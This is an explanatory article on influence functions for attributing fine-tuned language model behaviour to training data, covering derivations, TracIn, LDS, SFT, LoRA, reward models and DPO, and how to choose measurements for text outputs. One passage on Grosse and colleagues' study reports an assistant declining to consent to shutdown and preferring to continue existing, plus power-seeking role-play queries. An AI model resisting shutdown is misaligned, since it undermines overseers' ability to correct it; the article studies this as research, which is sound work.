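# Influence functions for fine-tuned language models with text outputs and preference objectives

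## Influence functions and how language models are fine-tuned

An influence function estimates how a fitted model would change if one of its training examples were given slightly more or less weight. The idea comes from robust statistics in the 1970s. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it into deep learning, and *Under the Influence* (2026) still lists it among the most widely studied approaches to training data attribution, the problem of tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data.

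In a typical case, a company takes a language model pretrained on a large body of general text and fine-tunes it by training it further on a few thousand example conversations. Afterwards the model flatters its users, and someone wants to know which conversations caused that. The direct way to find out is to leave out each conversation in turn, retrain the model and see what changes, which takes several thousand training runs. An influence function estimates the same changes from the finished model alone.

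*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) reports influence estimates for language models with up to 52 billion parameters, but only pretrained ones, and leaves fine-tuning for future work. Its plain-language companion, Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data*, explains why this gap matters: developers align models by fine-tuning them, sometimes on example responses and sometimes with reinforcement learning, and each kind of training may change a model in ways nobody expected.

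### The formula

Let $\theta$ stand for all the model's adjustable numbers, its parameters, in one long vector. Let $L(z,\theta)$ be the loss on a training example $z$, a number that is low when the model fits the example well. Training on examples $z_1,\dots,z_n$ looks for the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss

$$R(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(z_i,\theta).$$

Now give one example $z$ an extra weight $\epsilon$, so that training minimises $R(\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)$ instead. Setting $\epsilon=1/n$ adds a second copy of the example, and $\epsilon=-1/n$ removes it. The minimum moves to a new place $\hat\theta_\epsilon$. At any minimum the gradient (the vector of first derivatives) is zero. This is the stationarity condition, and it must hold at the new minimum too:

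$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon)=0.$$

Call the shift $\Delta=\hat\theta_\epsilon-\hat\theta$. If $\epsilon$ is small, so is $\Delta$, and a first-order expansion around the old minimum gives

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta)+\epsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)+\left[H+\epsilon\nabla^2L(z,\hat\theta)\right]\Delta\approx 0,$$

where $H=\nabla^2R(\hat\theta)$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, the Hessian, or curvature for short. The first term is zero because $\hat\theta$ minimised $R$. The term $\epsilon\nabla^2L(z,\hat\theta)\,\Delta$ multiplies two small quantities, so the derivation drops it. What remains is $\Delta\approx-\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$.

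A shift in billions of parameters is hard to interpret, so the last step translates it into one number of interest. The output or behaviour whose causes someone seeks is the query, and the measurement $f(\theta)$ is a single differentiable number that stands for it, such as the log-probability of a flattering reply. The chain rule then gives the influence score of $z$ on $f$:

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z)=\frac{d f(\hat\theta_\epsilon)}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0}=-\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

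Read from right to left, the formula starts with the training gradient $\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$, the direction in which the loss on the example rises fastest. Giving the example more weight therefore pushes the parameters the opposite way. The inverse curvature $H^{-1}$ determines how far they move in response, and they move less in directions where the loss on the whole training set rises more steeply. The measurement gradient $\nabla f(\hat\theta)$ then converts this movement into a change in the query.

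Koh and Liang describe the middle factor, $H^{-1}$, as the resistance of the other training points. They tested the effect of omitting it on a logistic regression that told handwritten 1s from 7s. Without $H^{-1}$, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a test image of a 7, because pixel values are never negative and so the dot product of two images can't be either. When they included the curvature, many of the 7s proved harmful. A score that omits curvature and compares the two gradients directly is called a gradient similarity. It takes little compute, and much of the work on language models relies on it despite this flaw.

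The order of multiplication affects the amount of computation. We can multiply the measurement gradient by $H^{-1}$ once per query, then take the dot product of the result with each training gradient. A million candidate examples then need only one computationally intensive solve per query.

Each step of the derivation depends on an assumption. The term $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ vanished because training had reached a minimum. Solving for $\Delta$ requires an invertible $H$, which Koh and Liang ensured by assuming a strictly convex, twice-differentiable training loss. The weight $\epsilon$ multiplies only one term, so the loss must be a sum over examples that do not change with the parameters. The expansion stops at first order, so the change in weight must be small. Where $H$ is not invertible or has negative eigenvalues, the usual remedy is damping, which adds a small constant $\lambda$ to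 its diagonal.

### Three numbers, worked through

A simple example is a model with one parameter, $\theta$, which it predicts for every input. Fitting it to 2, 4 and 9 with the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-x)^2$ gives their mean, $\hat\theta=5$. The measurement is the parameter itself. The curvature is $H=1$ and the training gradient of the 9 is $5-9=-4$, so its influence score is $+4$. Removing the 9 corresponds to $\epsilon=-1/3$, so the formula predicts a fit of $5-4/3\approx3.67$. Refitting to 2 and 4 gives 3, so the formula underestimates the change.

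| Example removed | Influence score | Predicted fit | Actual fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −3 | 6.00 | 6.50 |
| 4 | −1 | 5.33 | 5.50 |
| 9 | +4 | 3.67 | 3.00 |

All three predictions fall short by a third of the true movement because of the term that the derivation dropped. Removing an example also removes its share of the curvature, so the remaining objective has curvature $2/3$, but the formula still divides by 1. Dividing the shift of $4/3$ by $2/3$ instead gives the exact answer, 2.

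Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, base their correction on this observation. For generalized linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression, they multiply each example's estimate by $1/(1-h)$, where the leverage $h$ is the share of the curvature that the example itself supplies. Here $h=1/3$ and the factor is $3/2$. With a thousand numbers instead of three, $h$ would be $1/1000$ and the error would be negligible. But when a model has about as many parameters as examples, or more, a single example can supply most of the curvature in some direction. When Rubinstein and Hopkins removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data from logistic regressions on images, emails and sounds, the plain formula typically underestimated the effect and the rescaled one tracked it closely. The difference shrank under strong regularization, an added penalty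 on large parameters that also adds curvature.

The formula can underestimate some scores more than others, which can change how points are ranked. For the mean, it shrinks every score by the same factor, which does little harm. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) gives a linear regression in which the formula ranks one point first, although removing a different point, an outlier with high leverage, changes the prediction most.

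### Which way is positive

From here on, a positive influence score means that giving a training example more weight increases the measured quantity. If that quantity is the log-probability of a reply, examples with positive scores promote the reply. If it is the loss on a validation set, examples with positive scores are harmful, because giving them more weight raises the loss.

Papers differ on the sign of influence scores, and a reader who mixes their conventions will rank examples in reverse order. Koh and Liang's formula has the sign adopted here. So does the formula in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which therefore describes examples with positive scores on validation loss as "negatively-contributing". *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) puts an extra minus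 sign in front, so examples that support the prediction get positive scores. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) prints the formula with no minus sign, and Rubinstein and Hopkins define influence as the effect of dropping an example, which also reverses the sign.

### Retraining, TracIn and the LDS

Leave-one-out retraining is the reference point for all such estimates. It means training again without one example, keeping everything else the same, and recording the change in the measurement. Koh and Liang compared influence estimates with retraining on a logistic regression for handwritten digits with 55,000 training images. For the 500 images with the largest scores, predicted and actual changes in test loss matched closely. They also tested a small convolutional network, with 2,616 parameters, that had not converged after 500,000 training steps. With damping, predictions for the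 100 most influential images had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual changes. That result deserves some caution as evidence about full retraining, because the "retrained" networks started from the finished parameters and ran for 30,000 more steps, while a network trained from scratch can end up further from the original parameters.

Leave-one-out can underestimate the influence of duplicated examples. If the training set contains two copies of a conversation, deleting either one may change almost nothing, so both seem unimportant even if together they taught the model a habit. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) raises this objection and proposes an alternative, TracIn. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) explains that earlier methods define influence through changes to the training set, whereas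 TracIn keeps the set fixed and tracks how the parameters change during training.

Imagine training that uses one example per step. Each step changes the loss on a test example $z'$ a little, and TracIn credits that change to the training example $z$ used in the step. Under gradient descent with step size $\eta_t$, the parameters move by $-\eta_t\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$, so to first order the loss on $z'$ falls by $\eta_t\nabla L(z,\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z',\theta_t)$. Summing over every step that used $z$ would require a replay of the whole run. The practical version sums over a handful of saved copies of the model, or checkpoints, $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_k$:

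$$\text{TracIn}(z,z')=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla L(z,\theta_i)\cdot\nabla L(z',\theta_i).$$

TracIn doesn't use a Hessian or require training to have reached a minimum. In its idealised version, the credits of all training examples add up exactly to the total fall in the loss on $z'$ over training. A positive TracIn score means that the example lowered the loss, so the score needs a minus sign to match the convention above.

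TracIn measures how much an example contributed along the path the model took in training, which can differ from what would happen without that example. Relying on checkpoints also adds error, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that using only selected ones may undermine accuracy. The formula also assumes plain gradient descent. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, adapt it to Adam, the usual optimizer for instruction tuning, by replacing the training gradient with Adam's update. In Garima and colleagues' main test, on an image classifier with 10% of its training labels deliberately wrong, TracIn placed more than 80% of the mislabelled images in the top fifth of its ranking, while influence functions placed fewer than half there. Both methods used only the network's last layer, and finding bad labels is a different task from predicting the outcome of retraining.

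The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced, tests that prediction directly. An evaluator draws random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training data, all of the same size, trains a model on each and records the measurement. For each subset the attribution method predicts the sum of the scores of the examples in it. The LDS is the rank correlation $\rho$ between actual and predicted values:

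$$\text{LDS}=\rho\Big(\big\{f(\hat\theta(S_j))\big\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \Big\{\sum_{z_i\in S_j}\mathcal{I}_f(z_i)\Big\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big).$$

Evaluators then average it over many queries. Park and colleagues put the number of models needed at 100 to 500.

The two-element subsets of the three numbers, {2, 4}, {2, 9} and {4, 9}, have means 3, 5.5 and 6.5 and summed scores −4, 1 and 3. The order agrees, so the LDS is a perfect 1, even though the formula underestimated each change in the mean by a third. The LDS doesn't measure whether the predicted changes are the right size. It is still a stricter test than the retrieval benchmarks that *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) presents alongside it, which check whether a method ranks known supporting examples first and involve no retraining.

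### What fine-tuning minimises

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. For a response $y$ of $T$ tokens the next-token loss is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(x,y)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the response tokens before position $t$. The sum equals $-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$, the negative log-probability of the whole response. The context for each token is always the given text, whatever the model would have written itself, and this practice is teacher forcing. If the target says "Paris is the capital" and the model would have started with "The", the second token's loss still takes "Paris" as its context. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) minimises this loss over a set of prompts with target responses. The prompt serves only as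 context. Some implementations divide the sum by $T$, as Xia and colleagues do, and that changes how much a long response weighs.

Many fine-tuning runs leave most of the model untouched. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each chosen weight matrix $W_0$, of size $d\times k$, and add a trainable product of two thin matrices:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA,\qquad B\in\mathbb{R}^{d\times r},\quad A\in\mathbb{R}^{r\times k}.$$

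The rank $r$ is far smaller than $d$ or $k$, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling constant. $A$ starts at random values and $B$ at zero, so the model is identical to the original when fine-tuning begins. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, applying LoRA with rank 4 to two kinds of attention matrices cut the stored checkpoint from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. For influence functions, $\theta$ then contains only the entries of $A$ and $B$, which makes it much smaller but still large. In Min and colleagues' experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model, each LoRA gradient had 42 million entries, while there were only 15,000 training examples.

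Writing an ideal response is often harder than saying which of two is better. A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$ and two responses, one that a labeler chose, $y^{+}$, and one that the labeler rejected, $y^{-}$. The Bradley–Terry model supposes that each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the difference in rewards determines how likely a labeler is to prefer one response over the other:

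$$P(y^{+}\succ y^{-}\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y^{+})-r(x,y^{-})\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

A reward model is usually a language model with an extra final layer that outputs a single number, $r_\theta(x,y)$. Training minimises the negative log-probability of the labels,

$$L_{\text{BT}}(x,y^{+},y^{-})=-\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^{+})-r_\theta(x,y^{-})\big).$$

The difference inside the brackets is the margin. As the margin rises from 0 to 2, the probability the model assigns to the labeler's choice rises from 0.5 to 0.88, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13.

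In the classical pipeline, reinforcement learning then trains the language model to earn high reward. The model writes its own responses, the reward model grades them, and a penalty with strength $\beta$ keeps the trained model close to a frozen copy, the reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\text{KL}\big(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

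KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. The model that solves the problem above has a known form, with $p(y\mid x)$ proportional to $p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives $\beta\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. That term is the same for both responses and cancels in the margin. Direct preference optimization (DPO) therefore puts the log-ratios straight into the Bradley–Terry loss:

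$$L_{\text{DPO}}(x,y^{+},y^{-})=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y^{+}\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^{+}\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y^{-}\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x)}\right).$$

### Where the assumptions give way

Supervised fine-tuning comes closest to the classical setting. Teacher forcing keeps the target texts fixed, so the loss is a sum over fixed examples. But runs usually stop before reaching an optimum, so the Hessian may have negative eigenvalues. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their settings and named uncertain convergence during fine-tuning as one cause. The classical setting also assumes an invertible Hessian, and this assumption fails too. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, treat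 non-invertible Hessians as the normal condition of deep networks. LoRA adds another source of non-invertibility, because doubling $B$ and halving $A$ leaves their product unchanged. Unless training also penalises large weights, the loss stays constant as the two matrices are rescaled this way, so at a minimum the curvature in that direction is exactly zero.

The training loss for a reward model is still a sum over fixed examples, each a preference pair, but it may have no minimum. Once a model ranks every training pair correctly, scaling up all its rewards widens every margin, so the loss can always be lowered further. Adding a constant to all rewards also leaves the loss unchanged, so a bias term in the final layer adds another direction without curvature.

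The DPO loss can likewise keep falling towards zero indefinitely, and it also depends on a reference model. Rafailov and colleagues use the model from the preceding SFT stage as the reference when they have it. An SFT example then affects the DPO stage through both the starting point and the reference, but the DPO loss has no term for that example, so there is no weight $\epsilon$ to change. When the SFT model is unavailable, they fit a reference to the chosen responses in the preference data. Removing one pair then changes the reference, which changes the loss on every other pair. The formula leaves out this effect because it holds the reference constant.

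In reinforcement learning, the model learns from responses it samples itself, so the training examples are not fixed. Changing the weight of one prompt changes the model, which changes the responses it later samples and the rewards they receive. An influence formula applied to a log of past responses leaves out this effect because it holds those responses fixed.

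## Choosing what to measure when the output is a text

A classifier that reads handwritten digits assigns a probability to each of ten labels, so to explain why it read an image as a 7, we can measure the log-probability of the label 7. A generated text has no such obvious measurement. Suppose the flattering model from the first example receives a weak poem and replies "Yes, this is a wonderful poem", followed by two paragraphs of praise. Someone might ask why it wrote those exact words, why it praised the poem instead of criticising it, or why it praises almost every poem it gets. Each question needs its own measurement, and the same training examples can rank very differently under each.

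The measurement can be any differentiable function of the model's weights, as *Concept Influence* (2026) notes. Some measurements use probes on the model's internal activations, but the usual ones are computed from the probabilities that the model assigns to text. In the last row below, $b(y)$ is 1 if the response $y$ shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't.

| Measurement | Definition | Question it answers |
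|---|---|---|
| Whole response | $\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$ | Which examples made this exact text more likely? |
| Per token | $\frac1T\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$ | The same, on a scale that allows averaging over texts of different lengths |
| One decisive token | $\log\frac{p_\theta(a\mid x,y_{<t})}{p_\theta(a'\mid x,y_{<t})}$ | Which examples tipped the choice between $a$ and $a'$ at this position? |
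| Two responses | $\log p_\theta(y\mid x)-\log p_\theta(y'\mid x)$ | Which examples made the model favour one response over the other? |
| Behaviour rate | $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[b(y)]$ | Which examples made the behaviour more common? |

### The log-probability of a fixed text

Because teacher forcing always uses the given text as context, it can look like a shortcut. For the log-probability of a fixed text, though, it is exact. That log-probability is a sum over tokens, and the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives:

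$$\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

The earlier tokens $y_{<t}$ in each term come from the text being scored. They do not change with $\theta$, so the sum needs no extra term for a changing context.

Teacher forcing is also convenient because one pass through the model over the query and the given answer yields predictions for all the answer's tokens, whereas free generation must feed each new token back in before producing the next (*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, 2026). *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses teacher forcing because scoring a fixed answer avoids randomness from sampling.

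The score leaves out every other text the model might have written. "What a lovely piece of writing!" flatters the poet just as much as "Yes, this is a wonderful poem". If a training example shifts the model from the second phrasing to the first, the log-probability of the second falls. The example then gets a negative score for that reply, even though the model flatters as often as before.

The sum also gives some tokens far more weight than others. When a model chooses between two tokens, the derivative of $\log p$ is $(1-p)$ times the derivative of the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A token with probability 0.99 therefore contributes a hundredth of its log-odds derivative, while one with probability 0.55 contributes almost half. Tokens that the model could easily have replaced with others tend to dominate the sum, and many of these are choices of wording.

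Dividing by the number of tokens doesn't help with this, because for a single query it multiplies every influence score by the same constant and leaves the ranking unchanged. It does matter when a measurement averages over several responses, because otherwise a long response can outweigh many short ones.

The fixed text can be one that the model wrote itself. *Usable XAI* (2024) describes a case study with 5,183 scientific abstracts, in which a fine-tuned model continued selected abstracts from their first three sentences. The influence scores were for the model's continuation, not the abstract's original text. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, also attribute whole generated sentences, which they consider more realistic than explaining a one-word completion such as "France" after "Paris is in".

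One method works backwards from the generated text, taking ten gradient steps that make it more likely and, separately, ten that make it less likely. It then scores each training passage by comparing the passage's loss under the two resulting models. In a test on four sentences from a small model trained on literary texts, removing the 20, 50 or 100 highest-scoring passages and retraining from scratch raised the loss on the sentences more than removing passages chosen by three rival methods. But the score is an absolute value, so it can't separate passages that made a sentence more likely from passages that made it less likely. Each result also applies to only one sampled sentence, and another sample from the same prompt would be a new query.

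### What whole-response scores showed in pretrained models

Before Grosse and colleagues' 2023 study, no one had applied influence functions to a model with more than 300 million parameters. They studied four pretrained language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. Each query paired a prompt $z_p$ with a completion $z_c$, and they measured $\log p_\theta(z_c\mid z_p)$, the log-probability of the whole completion. They approximated the curvature with EK-FAC, scanned at least 10 million training passages for most experiments, and looked only for passages that made the completion more likely.

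Many of the completions came from a fine-tuned assistant larger than any of the four models. The scores therefore concern how a pretrained model became able to produce a response, and do not explain why the assistant gave that response instead of another.

In the best-known query, a user asks the assistant to consent to being shut down, and it answers that it would prefer to continue existing. For the smallest model, the 20 most influential passages all shared short strings of words with the query but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest model, the most influential passage was a science-fiction scene in which a spacecraft's crew talks with its computer, Hal, and the second described a man struggling to survive in a desert. When Grosse and colleagues translated the query into Korean and Turkish, the top English passages had almost no influence on the translated queries in the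 smallest model, but their influence grew with model size.

The choice of measurement helps explain some of the odder results. In one query, the assistant gave a comic answer about Canada's prime minister in which the rock band Nickelback becomes the official government band. For the smallest model, a passage about Nickelback's Grammy nomination had an influence of 2.57. Every token of the completion contributes to the measurement, so a passage that makes the band's name more likely can score high even if it has nothing to do with parody. For the largest model, the top 50 passages included political satire and fake news articles.

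Grosse and colleagues interpret a score as the estimated effect of adding one copy of a passage to the training set. An influence of 1 means that the extra copy raises the log-probability of the completion by 1, which multiplies its probability by about 2.7. In the largest model, values above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight queries they plotted had a passage above 1. The highest scores followed a power law, and in the 22-billion-parameter model the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the positive influence, depending on the query. They conclude that typical responses draw on many passages rather than repeating a few. As a check, they used famous quotations as queries, and the top passages contained the exact quotation.

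They also found that word order strongly affected influence. They invented a fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and measured the influence of made-up training sentences on it. Sentences that gave the description first and the name second had high influence. Reversing the order lowered the influence, and deleting the description from a reversed sentence did not change it further, so the remaining influence came from the name alone. Translation showed the same pattern. A passage of English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations had an influence of 0.116 on an English-to-Mandarin query, compared with 0.030 when the Mandarin came first.

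For queries in which the assistant played a power-seeking AI, the most influential training passages were almost all from articles about the catastrophic risks of AI. Grosse and colleagues take this as evidence that the model was imitating rather than planning, but they note that it could have learned to plan from so many passages that none stands out.

These findings describe the influence scores, and nobody has checked them by retraining the models, which would have been prohibitively expensive. Grosse and colleagues warn that training might generalise across word orders in ways a local approximation can't capture. They also excluded passages from their lists if the influence came from only a handful of tokens. Such passages often looked irrelevant, but it is unclear whether their scores reflect errors or real influence.

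### When one token decides the response

In the poem example, most of what the user cares about depends on whether the reply starts with "Yes" or "No". If those are the only two options and "Yes" has probability 0.55, its log-odds are $\log(0.55/0.45)\approx0.20$. Under greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most probable token, any larger drop in the log-odds changes the first word to "No", and the rest of the reply will probably follow. If "Yes" starts at 0.99, the log-odds are $\log(0.99/0.01)\approx4.6$, so changing the first word takes a drop 23 times as large.

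Suppose that removing a group of training examples lowers the log-odds of "Yes" by 0.30 on each of three prompts.

| Probability of "Yes" before | Drop needed to flip | Probability after a drop of 0.30 | Greedy reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.475 | Changes to "No" |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.634 | Still "Yes" |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.987 | Still "Yes" |

The influence on the log-odds is the same in every row, but one user gets a completely different response and the other two see no change. With sampling, the change is gradual, and "Yes" becomes 7.5 percentage points less common on the first prompt and 0.3 points less common on the last. Either way, an influence score is hard to interpret without the starting log-odds.

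The log-probability of the original reply does not reveal the flip. Its first term falls by about 0.15 on the first prompt, which looks modest. The log-probability can also change substantially when the output does not. If each of 200 tokens gains 0.01 in log-probability, the whole reply becomes more than seven times as likely, but a user who decodes greedily sees no change if those tokens were already the most probable ones. Li and colleagues object that a change in parameters need not change behaviour, and thresholds like these are one way this can happen.

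### Comparing two responses

Measuring a single decisive token is useful only if that token determines the outcome being studied. Otherwise, the measurement can compare two complete responses. The influence score is linear in the measurement gradient, so the score for the difference between the responses equals the difference between their scores. If the responses begin with the same words, those tokens have the same context in both and cancel exactly. After the first differing token, the contexts differ, so even identical words contribute different gradients.

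In *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022) traced factual errors in summaries by comparing a model's wrong output with a version that a person had minimally corrected. This comparison picks out training examples that make the error more likely relative to its correction. The correction is useful because, unlike in two-class classification, making a wrong text less likely doesn't necessarily make the right one more likely. The lost probability can go to other sentences, including wrong ones.

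In one test, Ladhak and colleagues planted errors in news summaries, for example by replacing "England" with "China" in some summaries of articles about England. Their method found the planted errors with a mean average precision of 0.93, where 1 would mean that every error ranked above every clean example. On real *New York Times* data, removing the examples it flagged and retraining cut invented names by 70%, against 20% for the strongest alternative. These results can't be credited to the comparison alone, because the method also replaced gradient products with changes in loss after a few training steps, and trained a classifier on the resulting scores.

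Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, applied a contrastive measurement within the influence formula itself. They wanted to know which training sentences teach a model grammar, and used pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, such as "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" and the same sentence ending in "herself". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher log-probability. The share of pairs it gets right can't serve as the measurement, because a small change in the parameters usually leaves it unchanged and occasionally makes it jump. Dai and colleagues therefore used a smooth substitute. With $d$ for the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one,

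$$\ell=-\log\sigma(d),\qquad \nabla\ell=-\sigma(-d)\,\nabla d.$$

This has the same form as the Bradley–Terry loss. The factor $\sigma(-d)$ gives a pair with $d=0.2$ a weight of 0.45 and a pair with $d=4.6$ a weight of 0.01, so pairs close to flipping get the most weight. Each log-probability is a sum over tokens, not divided by length.

Dai and colleagues trained five small models on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences, then ranked the sentences by influence for each of 15 grammatical phenomena. They set aside sentences that contained the phenomenon itself and removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the data. They then retrained from the same starting parameters with the same data order and tested the models on new pairs. For every phenomenon and every model, accuracy fell further than when they removed random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. The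 extra fall averaged between 3 and 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The effect was also specific to the phenomenon. Relative to the original models, removing the sentences selected for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, while removing those selected for another phenomenon lowered it by 0.3.

This is good evidence that the scores found sentences that mattered for the stated comparison. But Dai and colleagues trained models of only 67 million parameters from scratch, so the result doesn't show what would happen in fine-tuning. Accuracy fell further for phenomena that the original models handled poorly (rank correlation −0.78). Dai and colleagues suggest that barely learned rules depend on a few sentences or on fragile surface patterns. Pairs that start close to the flipping point could produce the same correlation, because a small shift can reverse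 them.

### The rate of a behaviour

Someone who wants to know why the model flatters at all has no particular response in mind. The natural measurement is the probability that a sampled response flatters, which is a sum over every possible response:

$$B(\theta)=\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)\,b(y).$$

The label $b(y)$ depends on the text and not on the parameters, so only the probabilities need differentiating. Since $\nabla p=p\,\nabla\log p$,

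$$\nabla B=\sum_y b(y)\,p_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[b(y)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

Either a person or a program can judge whether a response flatters, because $b$ needs no derivative. Each $\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$ is still the exact teacher-forced gradient from before, but the texts now have to come from the model.

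The full sum has too many terms to compute, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens. We can instead sample $K$ responses and average $b(y)\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$ over them, but this estimate is noisy. For example, suppose a model has a single parameter, the log-odds of flattering, and flatters 10% of the time. The true derivative of the rate is $0.1\times0.9=0.09$. A flattering sample contributes 0.9 and any other sample contributes 0, so the standard deviation of one sample is 0.27, three times the true derivative. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true value takes 900 samples. If the model flatters 1% of the time, it takes 9,900.

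Real responses add more noise, because each one's gradient also includes terms for all the wording that has nothing to do with flattery. These terms average out only over many samples. Subtracting a constant from $b$ can help. Probabilities always sum to 1, so the average of $\nabla\log p_\theta$ is zero and the constant doesn't bias the estimate. In the one-parameter example, subtracting the rate itself reduces the 900 samples to about 710. The same fact gives the gradient of the rate's log-odds a simple form:

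$$\nabla\log\frac{B}{1-B}=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\mid b=1\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\mid b=0\big].$$

On this scale, measuring a behaviour rate amounts to comparing two responses, averaged over the model's own responses with and without the behaviour.

The samples must also come from the distribution whose probabilities appear in the gradient. Berdoz and colleagues sampled their factual sentences from the 50 most probable tokens at each step, with a repetition penalty. This is harmless when the query is one fixed sentence, but a rate estimated from such samples would be the rate under the truncated and penalized distribution. Under greedy decoding, each prompt has a single output, so the rate changes in jumps and its derivative is almost always zero.

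Reinforcement learning uses the same identity under the name REINFORCE. *Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection* (2025) considers using it to choose training data, where each sample requires training another model, and finds that this takes too much computation even with five samples per step. Influence functions avoid this retraining. We can average the $K$ gradients and then multiply by the inverse curvature once, so extra samples require only more generation and more gradients.

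A ranking based on sampled responses might also change if the responses were drawn again. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested attribution for a behaviour planted in a 1.5-billion-parameter model through reinforcement learning, controlling for random seeds and for the particular responses drawn. Ranking training steps by gradient size, without reference to any behaviour, did 4.2 to 4.5 times better than chance and matched or beat the best targeted method on two of three seeds. On all three seeds, however, the gradient of the tokens that triggered the behaviour aligned with a target built where the behaviour occurs.

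Replacing the rate with the log-probability of example responses takes less compute. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* for abstention, where a model declines to answer a question it can't reliably answer. They paired 300 such questions with responses that decline, averaged the log-probability per token, and ranked fine-tuning examples by their influence on that average. Then they retrained four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters with 2.5% of the examples deleted or given double weight, and counted how often the models abstained. The abstention rate changed inconsistently, sometimes in the direction opposite to the prediction.

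The substitute may partly explain the failure. A model can become more likely to produce one particular refusal without refusing more often, and it can also refuse more often with different wording. But the experiment also used approximate curvature and made large changes in weight, so we can't tell how much of the failure came from the choice of measurement. The ranking contained some information about the behaviour. When Luo and colleagues rewrote the responses of the selected examples to encourage abstention, the abstention rate rose more than when they did the same to random examples.

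## From token gradients to one score per training example

The measurement settles one side of the influence formula. On the other side is the training gradient, and for a text it combines many smaller gradients. In the next-token loss, each of a response's $T$ tokens contributes a term $\ell_t$ with its own gradient $g_t=\nabla\ell_t$. An influence score needs a single vector per example, and the usual choices are the sum and the average:

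$$G_{\text{sum}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}g_t,\qquad G_{\text{mean}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}g_t.$$

Dividing by length changes which training examples rank highest, because the examples differ in length. Dividing the measurement by its length left the ranking unchanged because, for a single query, that divides every example's score by the same number.

### The weighting the trainer used

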